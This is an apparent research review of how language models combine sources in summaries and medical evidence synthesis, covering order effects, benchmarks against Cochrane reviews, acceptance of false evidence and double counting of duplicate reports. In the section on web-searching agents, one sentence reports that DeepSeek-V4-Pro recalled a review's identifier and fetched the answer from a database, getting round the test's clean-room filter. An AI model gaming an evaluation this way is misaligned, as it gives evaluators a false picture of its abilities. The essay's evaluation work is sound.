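Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether summaries are more faithful to documents in some positions than in others. A summary whose five sentences each accurately report a different document would look only 20% faithful if checked against any one of them, so the researchers first matched each sentence with the document that best supported it. On four of their six datasets, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the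 first and last ones. However, Mixtral models were mainly more faithful to documents at the beginning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better in the middle of the 100-document sets.

The pattern was less clear when the documents were rearranged by importance. The table shows the faithfulness scores of GPT-4o's summaries with the most important documents in each of three positions.

| Dataset | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
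|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific articles) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical articles) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (scientific articles) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100-document sets) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Summaries were least faithful with the important material in the middle of the input on two datasets, and most faithful with it there on two others. Wan and colleagues write that summaries are generally most faithful when the input is in its original order or the important material comes first. But on four of the five datasets, scores were higher with the important material last than with it first, by less than a point on three and by 22 points on the one with the longest inputs. Wan and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on the end when the input is very long.

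The order of the sources can also affect how summaries are evaluated. When GPT-4o judged whether all the sources together supported a summary, rearranging the sources changed its balanced accuracy against human labels by up to 7.8 points. An experiment on source order that uses such a judge should therefore give the judge the sources in a fixed order or have it check each source separately.

Newer models don't all favor early sources. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave nine models two or four videos at once and asked for a separate summary of each. They measured how much of a human-written reference each summary covered. With pairs of short videos of household activities, GPT-5.4 covered the first video better and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered the second better. Many such preferences shrank or reversed with four videos.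 Each setting had only 27 groups of videos, so some of the larger effects may be noise.

Xu and colleagues use two measures, the first of which can miss low coverage of the middle videos. It weights coverage in the four positions by −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, then divides by total coverage, so it detects a preference for early or late videos. The second subtracts average coverage at the edges from average coverage in the middle. For example, if coverage is 50%, 40%, 40% and 50%, the first measure is 0 and the second is −10 points. Xu and colleagues found milder real cases, including one model that scored only 0.07% on the first measure and −2.65 points on the second.

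### When a new order changes the answer

Studies that ask for an explicit answer come closer to testing the overall conclusion a model draws from its sources. In one case from *When Evidence Conflicts: Uncertainty and Order Effects in Retrieval-Augmented Biomedical Question Answering* (2026), one document presented exercise as a way to lower cholesterol and the other stated that exercise does not lower it directly. The small model Qwen3-8B answered yes when one document came first and no when the other did, with near certainty both times. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have no hint that the sources disagreed or that their order had determined the answer.

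Models that reason step by step before answering may be less affected by the order of the sources. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models' answers when the conflicting evidence came before the correct evidence and when it came after. The reasoning models generally had smaller gaps between the two orders than the general models did, and OpenAI's o3-mini was the most stable.

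Commercial models can give different answers to identical inputs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness, so a different answer after a shuffle doesn't always mean that the shuffle caused it. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models with up to six orders per question and counted a question as a flip if any answer differed. When retrieved documents were reordered, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 8% of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 on 11% and ChatGPT 5.5 on 26%, which was also the average for all 18 models.

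As a control, they then ran two Gemini models six times with the order unchanged. On medical questions with retrieved passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 20% of questions across different orders and on 11% with the same order. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 21% and 15%. Half or more of the flips might therefore have happened without any reordering. DeYoung and colleagues report no such control for GPT-4, so part of its variation may not be due to order either. Their fine-tuned systems don't have this problem because they used beam search, which gives the same output for the same input.

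The largest changes of verdict come from a counting task. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen models lists of 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels was more common. One of the five tasks used fragments of film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The majority label always applied to 55% of the items, and the same items appeared in seven orders, including ones with all the majority items first, last or in the middle.

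Two of the models usually ran out of space before answering. For the other thirteen, accuracy differed between the best and worst arrangements by between 40 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 91, for one of Google's smaller Gemma 4 models. Most did best with the majority first, and over half of the models did worst with it in the middle. Misreading individual items probably doesn't explain these differences, because the researchers kept only items that two models had classified correctly on their own. Even a model that misread 10% of the items at random would almost never get the majority wrong if it counted them all.

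A model that judged only the first few hundred items would always be right when the majority came first and always wrong when it came last, so high accuracy with the majority first isn't evidence of careful counting. Qwen3-4B came close to this pattern on two of the tasks, with 100% accuracy when the majority came first and nearly 0% when it came last or in the middle. Reasoning didn't solve the problem at this length, as the reasoning model Qwen3.6-Plus still had a 50-point accuracy gap between arrangements.

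These lists are much longer than the 27 or so reviews behind a typical critics' consensus, though Chen and colleagues found order effects even with 100 items, the shortest lists they tried. Sorting the lists by label is an extreme test, but review sites often let users sort by rating, and a summarizer that received reviews in that order would get similar input. Order effects were generally larger when the two labels were closer to an even split. A film that 90% of critics liked is therefore more likely to get the same verdict in any order than one that 55% liked.

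## Do language models reach the same conclusions as systematic reviews?

In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) asked people with medical training to judge GPT-3's syntheses of the trials behind 50 Cochrane reviews. Many sets were too long for GPT-3 to read at once, so it summarized each abstract and then combined the summaries. The experts judged that those summaries supported most of the syntheses, but more than half of the syntheses disagreed with the Cochrane reviewers' conclusions. GPT-3 reported some benefit from the treatment in most cases.

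### The same trials, five possible answers

Comparing paragraphs takes experts a lot of time, so *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions instead. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, contains 284 questions about findings from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model receives the studies behind the finding, but not the review. It gets the full text of 114 of the 329 articles and only the abstracts of the rest.

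A model can answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" is correct if the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't draw a conclusion, and "insufficient data" is correct if no study had enough data to analyse. The answer key leaves out most hedging. "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" both count as "lower", so a perfect score wouldn't show that a model expresses the right degree of confidence.

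One question is about a procedure that closes a small hole in the heart to prevent strokes:

| | |
|---|---|
| Question | Is stroke prevention higher, lower or the same with device closure, compared with medical therapy? |
| Sources | Three trials, with p-values of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08 for their main results |
| Review's answer | No difference |
| DeepSeek V3's answer | Uncertain effect |
| Models that agreed with the review | 16 of 24 |

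The third trial also reported two secondary analyses, based on the treatment patients actually received, in which the device significantly reduced strokes. Cochrane reviewers usually prefer to compare all patients according to the group they were randomly assigned to. Polzak and colleagues think DeepSeek V3 overthought the question.

But "uncertain effect" was a reasonable answer. If all three trials favoured the device, combining their p-values with equal weight gives about 0.04. This shows that three non-significant results can be weak evidence for "no difference", though it isn't a recalculation of the review, because at least one of the main results also counted deaths.

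DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions. GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) reused the benchmark, and its breakdown of the answers implies that always choosing "no difference" would score about 33%. Reasoning models did not consistently beat ordinary ones, and extra training on medical text mostly lowered accuracy.

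Accuracy generally fell as the sources got longer, except for models with over 100 billion parameters. The number of sources made no clear difference. Even on questions with a single source, no model reached 60% accuracy. These questions require no aggregation, so much of the difficulty must come from reading the study or predicting how the reviewers interpreted it.

Formatting can't explain most of the errors, since even the valid answers were right only 58.1% of the time on average. But it does explain some of them. In one case, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered "lower" but got no credit because it put the word in bold. Eight models gave a valid answer to fewer than 60% of the questions.

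The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", and all of them did poorly when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference". The distinction matters to patients, because "no difference" means that the treatments work about equally well and "uncertain effect" means that nobody knows how they compare. The answer key may cause part of the confusion, because it counts "no significant difference" as "no difference" even when the confidence interval is so wide that reviewers could reasonably have called the effect uncertain.

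### Do models trust their sources too much?

DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every source agreed with the review's answer, and 41.21% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models, unlike experts, struggle to judge the quality of evidence and remain sceptical.

The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the team also used DeepSeek V3 to classify which sources agreed with the review. They gave it one source at a time and checked whether its answer matched the review's. This measures how DeepSeek V3 interprets a study, which may differ from what the study found. If a question has only one source, DeepSeek V3 answers the same question about the same article twice.

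Suppose there are 100 such questions and every study supports its review, but the model misreads 30 of the studies. The method will label 70 studies as agreeing and 30 as disagreeing. If the model repeats its answers in the main test, it will score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, even though none of the questions required scepticism.

DeepSeek V3 makes mistakes of this kind. One question compared a placebo with two doses of a cholera vaccine, with or without a booster. DeepSeek V3 instead compared two doses with three, and answered that the risk of cholera was "higher" with the vaccine.

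Pooling can also lead a review to contradict all of its sources. Each of the three small heart-attack trials constructed earlier suggests "no difference" on its own, but the correct pooled answer is "lower", so agreement is zero. A model that answers "no difference" has failed to pool the trials, and more scepticism would make that mistake more likely. MedEvidence has a similar question, about whether antibiotics before breast cancer surgery prevent infections. Some of the seven trials found a significant reduction and others did not, while the review concluded that antibiotics lower the risk. Only two of the 24 models got this right. DeepSeek V3 was one of them, but it did not try to pool the trials in its explanation, and Polzak and colleagues suspect that it may have been right by luck.

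No model answered any of the following three questions correctly, and DeepSeek V3 went wrong for a different reason each time:

| Question | Review | DeepSeek V3 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does daily testing instead of isolation change the rate of COVID-19 infection? (one trial) | Uncertain effect | No difference | Ignored missing data and a wide confidence interval |
| Does methylphenidate change fatigue? (one trial) | No difference | Lower | Compared each group with its own starting point |
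| Do surgical drains change the rate of lymphocysts, a kind of fluid-filled cyst? (two trials) | No difference | Uncertain effect | Did not reconcile conflicting results |

The first case clearly shows too little scepticism. The second is a statistical error, because a significant fall in fatigue with methylphenidate and a smaller, non-significant fall with placebo don't establish a significant difference between the groups. In the third, the model's answer expressed more doubt than the reviewers' conclusion.

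The models' tendency to avoid the answer "uncertain effect" is better evidence of overconfidence, because it doesn't depend on DeepSeek V3's labels. The models were also more accurate when reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. This partly repeats the previous finding, because the questions whose answer is "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data" mostly involve low-certainty evidence.

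Missing information may explain some of the overconfidence, since abstracts often omit the flaws that make reviewers doubt a trial. But it doesn't explain the answer about COVID-19 testing, because the full article was available. DeepSeek V3 does sometimes recognize weak evidence. In a trial of feeding checks in 87 newborns, two cases of a bowel disease occurred in one group and none in the other. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to answer "uncertain effect", and it cited the small numbers.

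Polzak and colleagues used a second prompt to encourage models to consider study quality. It told the model to summarize each study's design, population and level of evidence, propose an answer from that study, and then answer the question from the summaries. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. However, the prompt also replaced the articles with summaries and collected a separate answer from every study, which lends itself to vote counting.

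### Writing a conclusion instead of choosing one

In MedMeta, a benchmark from Ha and colleagues, models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from the abstracts of its primary studies. The benchmark covers 81 meta-analyses and 2,250 abstracts. Judges score each conclusion from 0 to 5. A 3 means that it has the main findings but lacks details, a 2 means that it misrepresents the core message, and a 0 means that it contradicts the published conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 3.17, when it worked from abstracts that a search system had picked from a collection of 25,000. The table shows three other conditions.

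| Model | Title only | Correct abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.70 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.17 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.98 |

In the "title only" condition, the model was given no studies. It split the title of the meta-analysis into smaller questions, answered them using only what it had learned in training, and revised its draft. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.90 this way, so giving it all the right abstracts added only 0.26 points. A conclusion that resembles the published one is therefore weak evidence that a model has synthesized any studies, because its training data may have covered the subject or included the meta-analysis itself.

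Ha and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to help choose the test cases. They had it assess whether each published conclusion could follow from the abstracts, and kept only 187 of 1,463 candidates before drawing the final 81. This was a sensible way to avoid impossible tasks, but it probably removed many of the hardest cases and may have favoured conclusions that Gemini can easily reach.

### Faithful to false sources

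The reversed abstracts in MedMeta were false but medically plausible, and every model turned them into a coherent false conclusion. Ha and colleagues call the models "obedient synthesizers rather than critical reasoners".

The prompt told the models to rely strictly on the abstracts and not to introduce outside knowledge. A perfect summarizer that followed those instructions would also get a very low score.

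It helps to split the error of a summary in two. Let $\theta$ be the true effect of a treatment. As before, $z$ is the aggregate stance of the sources and $g(\hat{y})$ is the stance of the summary. Then

$$g(\hat{y}) - \theta = \big[g(\hat{y}) - z\big] + \big[z - \theta\big]$$

The first bracket is the summarizer's error and the second is the sources' error. Suppose a drug's true log odds ratio for heart attack is −0.30, but reversed abstracts put it at +0.30. A faithful summary reports +0.30, so the first bracket is 0 and the second is 0.60. The summary matches the abstracts but gets the direction of the drug's effect wrong. A model that reported −0.30 from its training data instead of using the abstracts would be right about the drug, but only because its summarizing error of −0.60 cancelled the sources' error of 0.60.

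Ignoring sources is a poor general policy because it would make a model's summaries least useful when the evidence has changed. A model that disregards ten false abstracts because they conflict with its training data would also disregard ten sound new trials that had overturned an old belief.

The faithful summary is accurate for readers who want to know what these trials found, but dangerous for those who want to know whether the drug works, as most readers of medical summaries do. Its fault is that it repeats suspicious findings without comment. A writer can serve both groups by reporting the findings and adding that they contradict earlier evidence, which makes the summary no less faithful.

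Mo and colleagues tested how suspicious findings have to be before a model comments. They took the 203 MedEvidence questions whose answer is "higher", "lower" or "no difference", and replaced the treatment in both the question and the sources with a made-up word such as "blirbex", a different medical treatment, an object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. They tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer.

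Without sources, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the replacements than about the real treatments. When given the altered trial reports, they mostly gave the same answers as they had for the original reports. None refused to answer. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped a little, but the average increase in "uncertain" answers was below 13 percentage points for every model.

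The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned that anything was wrong. One model rationalized a SIM card as "a type of flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material". Another began calculating results for the "ladder arm" of a trial. When sources were present, up to 80% of outputs about toxic substances showed no sign that the model had noticed the problem.

Mo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell real treatments from everyday objects using the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They applied it while the model processed altered trials in which the treatment was a toaster. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labeled the toaster a treatment. This didn't happen when they scattered the word through random sentences from other trials, which suggests that the false evidence itself had overridden the model's existing representation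 of toasters.

Some of these replacements are more damning than others. "Blirbex" could be a new drug, and a reader who knew only the trial reports would have no reason to doubt it. A reader would have reason to doubt a trial of a bowling ball, especially one in which researchers supposedly injected it. Even there, "lower" may correctly describe what the studies report, but the answer lacks a warning. Mo and colleagues complain that current models don't seem to draw a line between faithfulness and safety, though they don't claim to know where it should be.

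Researchers tried two ways to keep two small models from accepting implausible evidence. In one, a second model flagged the implausible evidence. In the other, the model first answered from memory and then saw its own answer next to the sources. With both methods, the models were better at recognizing the problem and expressed slightly more uncertainty, but they still tended to accept the evidence. Real fabricated trials would probably be harder to catch, because they look more like MedMeta's plausible reversals than like an absurd trial of toasters.

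### Finding the evidence as well

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested AI systems that, like human reviewers, have to find the studies first. The systems search the web and then write a conclusion. The test used 268 Cochrane reviews published after the original models' training data ended. A "clean room" filter blocked the reviews themselves, pages that mentioned Cochrane, and search results from after the review's publication. This precaution was necessary because DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled one review's identifier and used it to fetch the answer from a database, until the team closed the loophole.

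A language model scores a conclusion by splitting it into single claims and checking each against the review. Precision is the share of claims that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. Recall is the share of the reviewers' own claims that the conclusion covers, and F1 combines the two. For example, if the review supports six of a conclusion's ten claims and contradicts one, the conclusion's precision is 0.54. If the conclusion also covers half of the reviewers' claims, its F1 is 0.52.

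| System | F1 from memory | F1 in the clean room | F1 with open web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| o3-deep-research | | 0.337 | 0.508 |

As in MedMeta, access to evidence helped surprisingly little. None of the three models tested from memory did meaningfully better when it could search in the clean room. The filter may have removed some useful pages, and the models may have remembered earlier versions of the same reviews, whose conclusions seldom change much. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang, 2025), each doubling of a review's citations was associated with roughly 30% higher odds of a correct answer from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, which is another sign that models draw on memory.

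Between 44.8% and 84.0% of the conclusions, depending on the system, contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. These rates make the disagreement look worse than it is, because the annotation guidelines count overstatement as contradiction and a conclusion with many claims is more likely to contain at least one contradiction. If each of 20 claims had a 3% chance of contradicting the review, 46% of conclusions would contain a contradiction. Still, the team examined 20 logs of the systems' work and found failures of synthesis in 18, such as expressing too much confidence in "very uncertain" evidence or inventing effect sizes. Only six showed problems with finding or selecting sources.

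Products already in use did similarly poorly, even with the Cochrane reviews available to them. Google's AI Overview scored 0.384, and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522.

Newer models have improved on this task but haven't solved it. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 in the clean room, up from 0.337 for the best original system, and no model exceeded 0.49 on precision, recall or F1. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95, but that is a check on the scoring method and not a fair human benchmark, because a second team of experts writing independently would presumably score lower. There appear to be no published results for 2026 models on MedEvidence or MedMeta, so the 62.4% and 3.17 scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do considerably better.

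The most encouraging results come from a system that divides a review into steps. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe otto-SR, which screens articles, extracts their data and supports the analysis. It reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, a task the researchers estimate would take about 12 work-years by traditional methods. Per review, it wrongly excluded a median of zero studies and found a median of two eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed. In the resulting meta-analyses, two reviews gained a statistically significant result, one lost it, and the other nine did not change in significance.

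According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system uses models such as GPT-4.1, which matched only 60.4% of the reviewers' answers in MedEvidence. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they are compatible. Otto-SR determines significance through a meta-analysis of extracted numbers, so no model has to infer it from the wording of the trial reports. The three changed results aren't necessarily errors, because an updated review can include trials that the original lacked. But reviewers must also judge how far to trust a significant result, and the models in MedEvidence did worst at that judgement.

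## Are several reports of the same finding counted more than once?

Before pooling results, reviewers have to work out which reports describe the same trial. A single trial can produce a main article and later analyses of side effects, subgroups or long-term outcomes. Cochrane's handbook tells reviewers to link these reports, so that the trial counts only once, and to keep any useful information each one adds.

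Inverse-variance weighting assumes that the estimates' errors are independent. The three constructed heart-attack trials each had a p-value near 0.10, and pooling them gave about 0.004. If the three reports were all about one trial, the p-value should have stayed near 0.10. Counting the trial three times leaves the estimated effect unchanged but makes it look far more certain.

Duplicates can also change the average. Three of the ten constructed film reviews were favourable. If four more newspapers reprint one of those three, a summarizer will receive fourteen texts, seven of them favourable. The share of favourable texts will have risen from 30% to 50%, although no other critic has reviewed the film.

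Reviews aren't duplicates just because they agree. If seven critics each watched the film and disliked the plot, their reviews count as seven opinions, even if they sound alike.

### The effective number of sources

Many reports fall between exact copies and independent findings. Suppose $k$ estimates have the same variance $v$, and the errors of every pair have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their mean is $v[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$. The mean of $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent estimates would have variance $v/k_{\text{eff}}$, so setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

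$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Five reports with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 count as about 1.67 independent reports. They count as five if $\rho$ is 0 and as one if $\rho$ is 1. As the number of reports grows, the effective number $k_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand reports count as fewer than two independent ones. The formula assumes that all reports are equally accurate and equally correlated, so it is a rough guide for real sources.

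In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue, and a formula pooled the estimates as if they were independent. The 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, they contained it 93% of the time. The experiment shows the harm double counting can do, but not whether language models double count, because a formula did the pooling.

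The text of two reports doesn't always show whether the second copies the first or confirms it independently. In Bara's example, two reports that are each right 70% of the time give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand. That answer is 70% likely to be right if the second report is a copy, and about 84.5% likely if it is independent. The reports could have identical wording in both cases, so a summarizer needs information about where they came from.

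### Several articles from one trial

Language models can recognize that two articles report on the same trial and still count them separately. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this on medical claims, including that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first saw an article on a trial called STRIVE, then had to choose which of two other articles came from an independent study. One was a later analysis of STRIVE, and the other was a report on a different trial, ARISE. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the ARISE report in all ten attempts.

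In separate calls, GPT-5.5 received the first STRIVE article and the later STRIVE analysis, and assessed the evidence for the claim. In all five attempts, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration. It made the same mistake with claims about an asthma drug and a kidney treatment, but not with exact repeats of an article.

Krishna and colleagues then gave models trial identifiers and instructed them to combine evidence by trial, testing this on two further topics. On both topics, GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still gave independent trials credit. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the error every time with or without the instruction.

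The main result comes from three medical topics. GPT-5.5 was consistent across five attempts at the same input, but those attempts aren't five separate findings. The error also concerned the label "independent corroboration", and a claim can deserve support even if a model miscounts the studies behind it.

Other models differ widely in how much the independence of reports affects their choices. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios with conflicting reports and varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. Varying independence changed how often GPT-5.4 chose a given answer by 70.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol relied almost entirely on each source's track record, which isn't necessarily a mistake because the scenarios had no single correct answer.

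### One wire story in three newspapers

Copies are common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019. The true share is probably higher, because many copies were outside the sample and the software couldn't detect reworded ones.

They then showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people, and asked whether each claim was true. Because the people were invented, the reports were almost the only evidence the models had. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted.

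| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Llama 3.2 responded only to the number of outlets, while phi4 also responded to repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 0.64 to 0.76 could be due to chance.

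The last column shows two opposite failures. Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly responded to the note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, while Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it. Three copies of a story should be about as convincing as one copy, but Gemini accepted none of the claims when the three reports came with the note, compared with 64% when it was given a single report. With the note, it also stopped accepting true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that Gemini treated the note as a warning and didn't use it to count sources.

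### Splitting and merging records

Software that feeds documents to a language model usually divides them into records, which can change how many sources there appear to be. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested false splits, which present one source as several records, and false merges, which put several sources into one record.

To test the effect of a false split, the researchers presented four 40-word passages from one document either as one 160-word record or as four records. To test a false merge, they did the same with passages from four separate sources. The words and their order were identical in both versions. Four small models then assigned probabilities to two prepared answers, one on each side of a disputed question.

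False splits added 10.27 to 32.66 percentage points to the probability of the answer that the passages supported, depending on the model and dataset. False merges lowered it by 9.13 to 31.79 points. A source can therefore gain or lose a lot of influence without any change to its text.

Part of this effect may come from formatting, because four records have more headers and separators than one. When the researchers gave both versions six slots and the same total length, and varied only how many slots held the text, the effects shrank to between 0.63 and 13.33 points. All 16 effects were still in the expected direction, though four were compatible with no effect. In another test, with invented product reviews and reports, the direction reversed for some models. For example, splitting one source into four records made Mistral-7B less likely to choose the answer that source supported.

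### Why counting each source once can backfire

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using problems where they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer (the correct probability given everything in the prompt).

In each problem, a hidden state is either 0 or 1. Two sources each give three reports about it, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. Dependence is the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are right, and the researchers set it to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. When dependence is 0, the three reports share a source label but err independently, as three critics at the same magazine might. When it is 1, the three reports always agree, as three reprints of one review would.

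The prompt stated all these numbers, along with the probability of each state before any reports. Suppose the two states start out equally likely and all six reports favour state 1:

| Dependence | Value of a source's three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Correct probability of state 1 | Probability if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 98% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89% | 78% |
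| 0.6 | 1.27 | 83% | 78% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 78% | 78% |

The formula for the effective number would give 1.88 and 1.36 in the middle rows. These values are slightly too high because the reports are yes-or-no statements rather than measurements with normally distributed errors.

The instruction told models to use only each source's earliest report and ignore the rest. That is correct for complete dependence, but in every other case it discards evidence. Four models answered 2,976 problems with and without it. Shao and colleagues measured error as the average squared distance from the correct probability. These are the results when reports erred independently:

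| Model | Error without the instruction | Error with it | Answers that matched the rule (of 744) |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5-5 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 744 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0.000 | 0.044 | 744 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 727 |
| gpt-6-luna | 0.079 | 0.065 | 165 |

Claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol were almost perfect without the instruction. When given it, they followed it exactly, which introduced a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Gpt-6-luna rarely did what the instruction asked, but the instruction still moved its answers somewhat closer to the correct ones. Without it, gpt-6-luna often just repeated the starting probability and made too little use of the reports.

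Whether the instruction helps depends on how large the model's error was to begin with. If a model follows the rule perfectly, its new error is the rule's own error:

$$\text{improvement} = \text{error without the instruction} - \text{error of the rule}$$

A model that already weighs the reports well can only lose, while one that weighs them badly may gain. Claude-haiku-5-5 did both, depending on how strongly the reports were correlated:

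| Dependence | Error of the rule | claude-haiku-5-5 without the instruction | claude-haiku-5-5 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

This model gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source at every level of dependence. When the reports were completely dependent, it counted three as about 2.9 when they were worth one, so the instruction removed nearly all of its error. When dependence was low, its overcounting caused less error than discarding two thirds of the reports.

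*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports a similar pattern on reasoning problems, where the same outside evidence could help weaker models and harm stronger ones.

A gentler note told the model that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note did almost no harm, but it also helped much less where correction was needed. When the reports were completely dependent, it reduced claude-haiku-5-5's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

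The near-perfect answers of the two strongest models depended on information that a summarizer rarely has. When a follow-up prompt described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the other numbers, claude-opus-5-5 matched the fully informed answer on 319 of 998 problems and gpt-6.1-sol on 435. Both had matched it on all 998 before. No one tells a model that summarizes reviews how correlated the critics' errors are, so its own weighting may be much worse than in the main experiment, and a strict instruction might do less harm or even help.

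### What this means for written summaries

Most of these studies measured verdicts, labels or probabilities, and none measured the stance of a full written summary. Liu and colleagues came closest, with a small test in which three models wrote a yes-or-no answer and one sentence of explanation. Repeating a source's records shifted the answers by 15.62 to 20.62 percentage points.

Duplicates likely influence summaries too, since a model that gives a claim a higher probability after reading three copies will probably write about it more confidently. The size of the effect is unknown. Unlike a single probability, a summary can describe its sources one by one, which would let readers notice the overlap.

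Counting reports of the same finding separately could make phrases such as "several studies confirm" false. GPT-5.5's mistake with the STRIVE articles, for example, would lead to a false statement if the model wrote that two studies had found a benefit. Checking each article separately wouldn't reveal the error, because both do report a benefit. Counting citations wouldn't reveal it either. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a scoring guide whose first step is to check whether at least two sources support an answer. Whether those sources are independent is left to a later step, so an answer that cited both STRIVE articles could pass the first.

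Summaries may also make double counting harder to detect later. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how the common origin of reports can become less visible as agents summarize them and pass them on. If the STRIVE trial appears as "a trial of erenumab" in one summary and "a recent migraine study" in another, a model that reads only the summaries can't identify them as the same trial.

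## In which directions do summaries drift?

Drift is the systematic part of a system's error, such as a tendency to make most films sound too good. Reading more summaries doesn't correct it. When the errors are random, with one film sounding too good and the next too bad, someone who reads many summaries still gets roughly the right picture.

For reviews, a simple equation separates the two. Let $z_i$ be the share of positive reviews of film $i$, and $g(\hat{y}_i)$ the share that its summary conveys. Then

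$$g(\hat{y}_i) - z_i = a + b\,(z_i - 0.5) + \varepsilon_i$$

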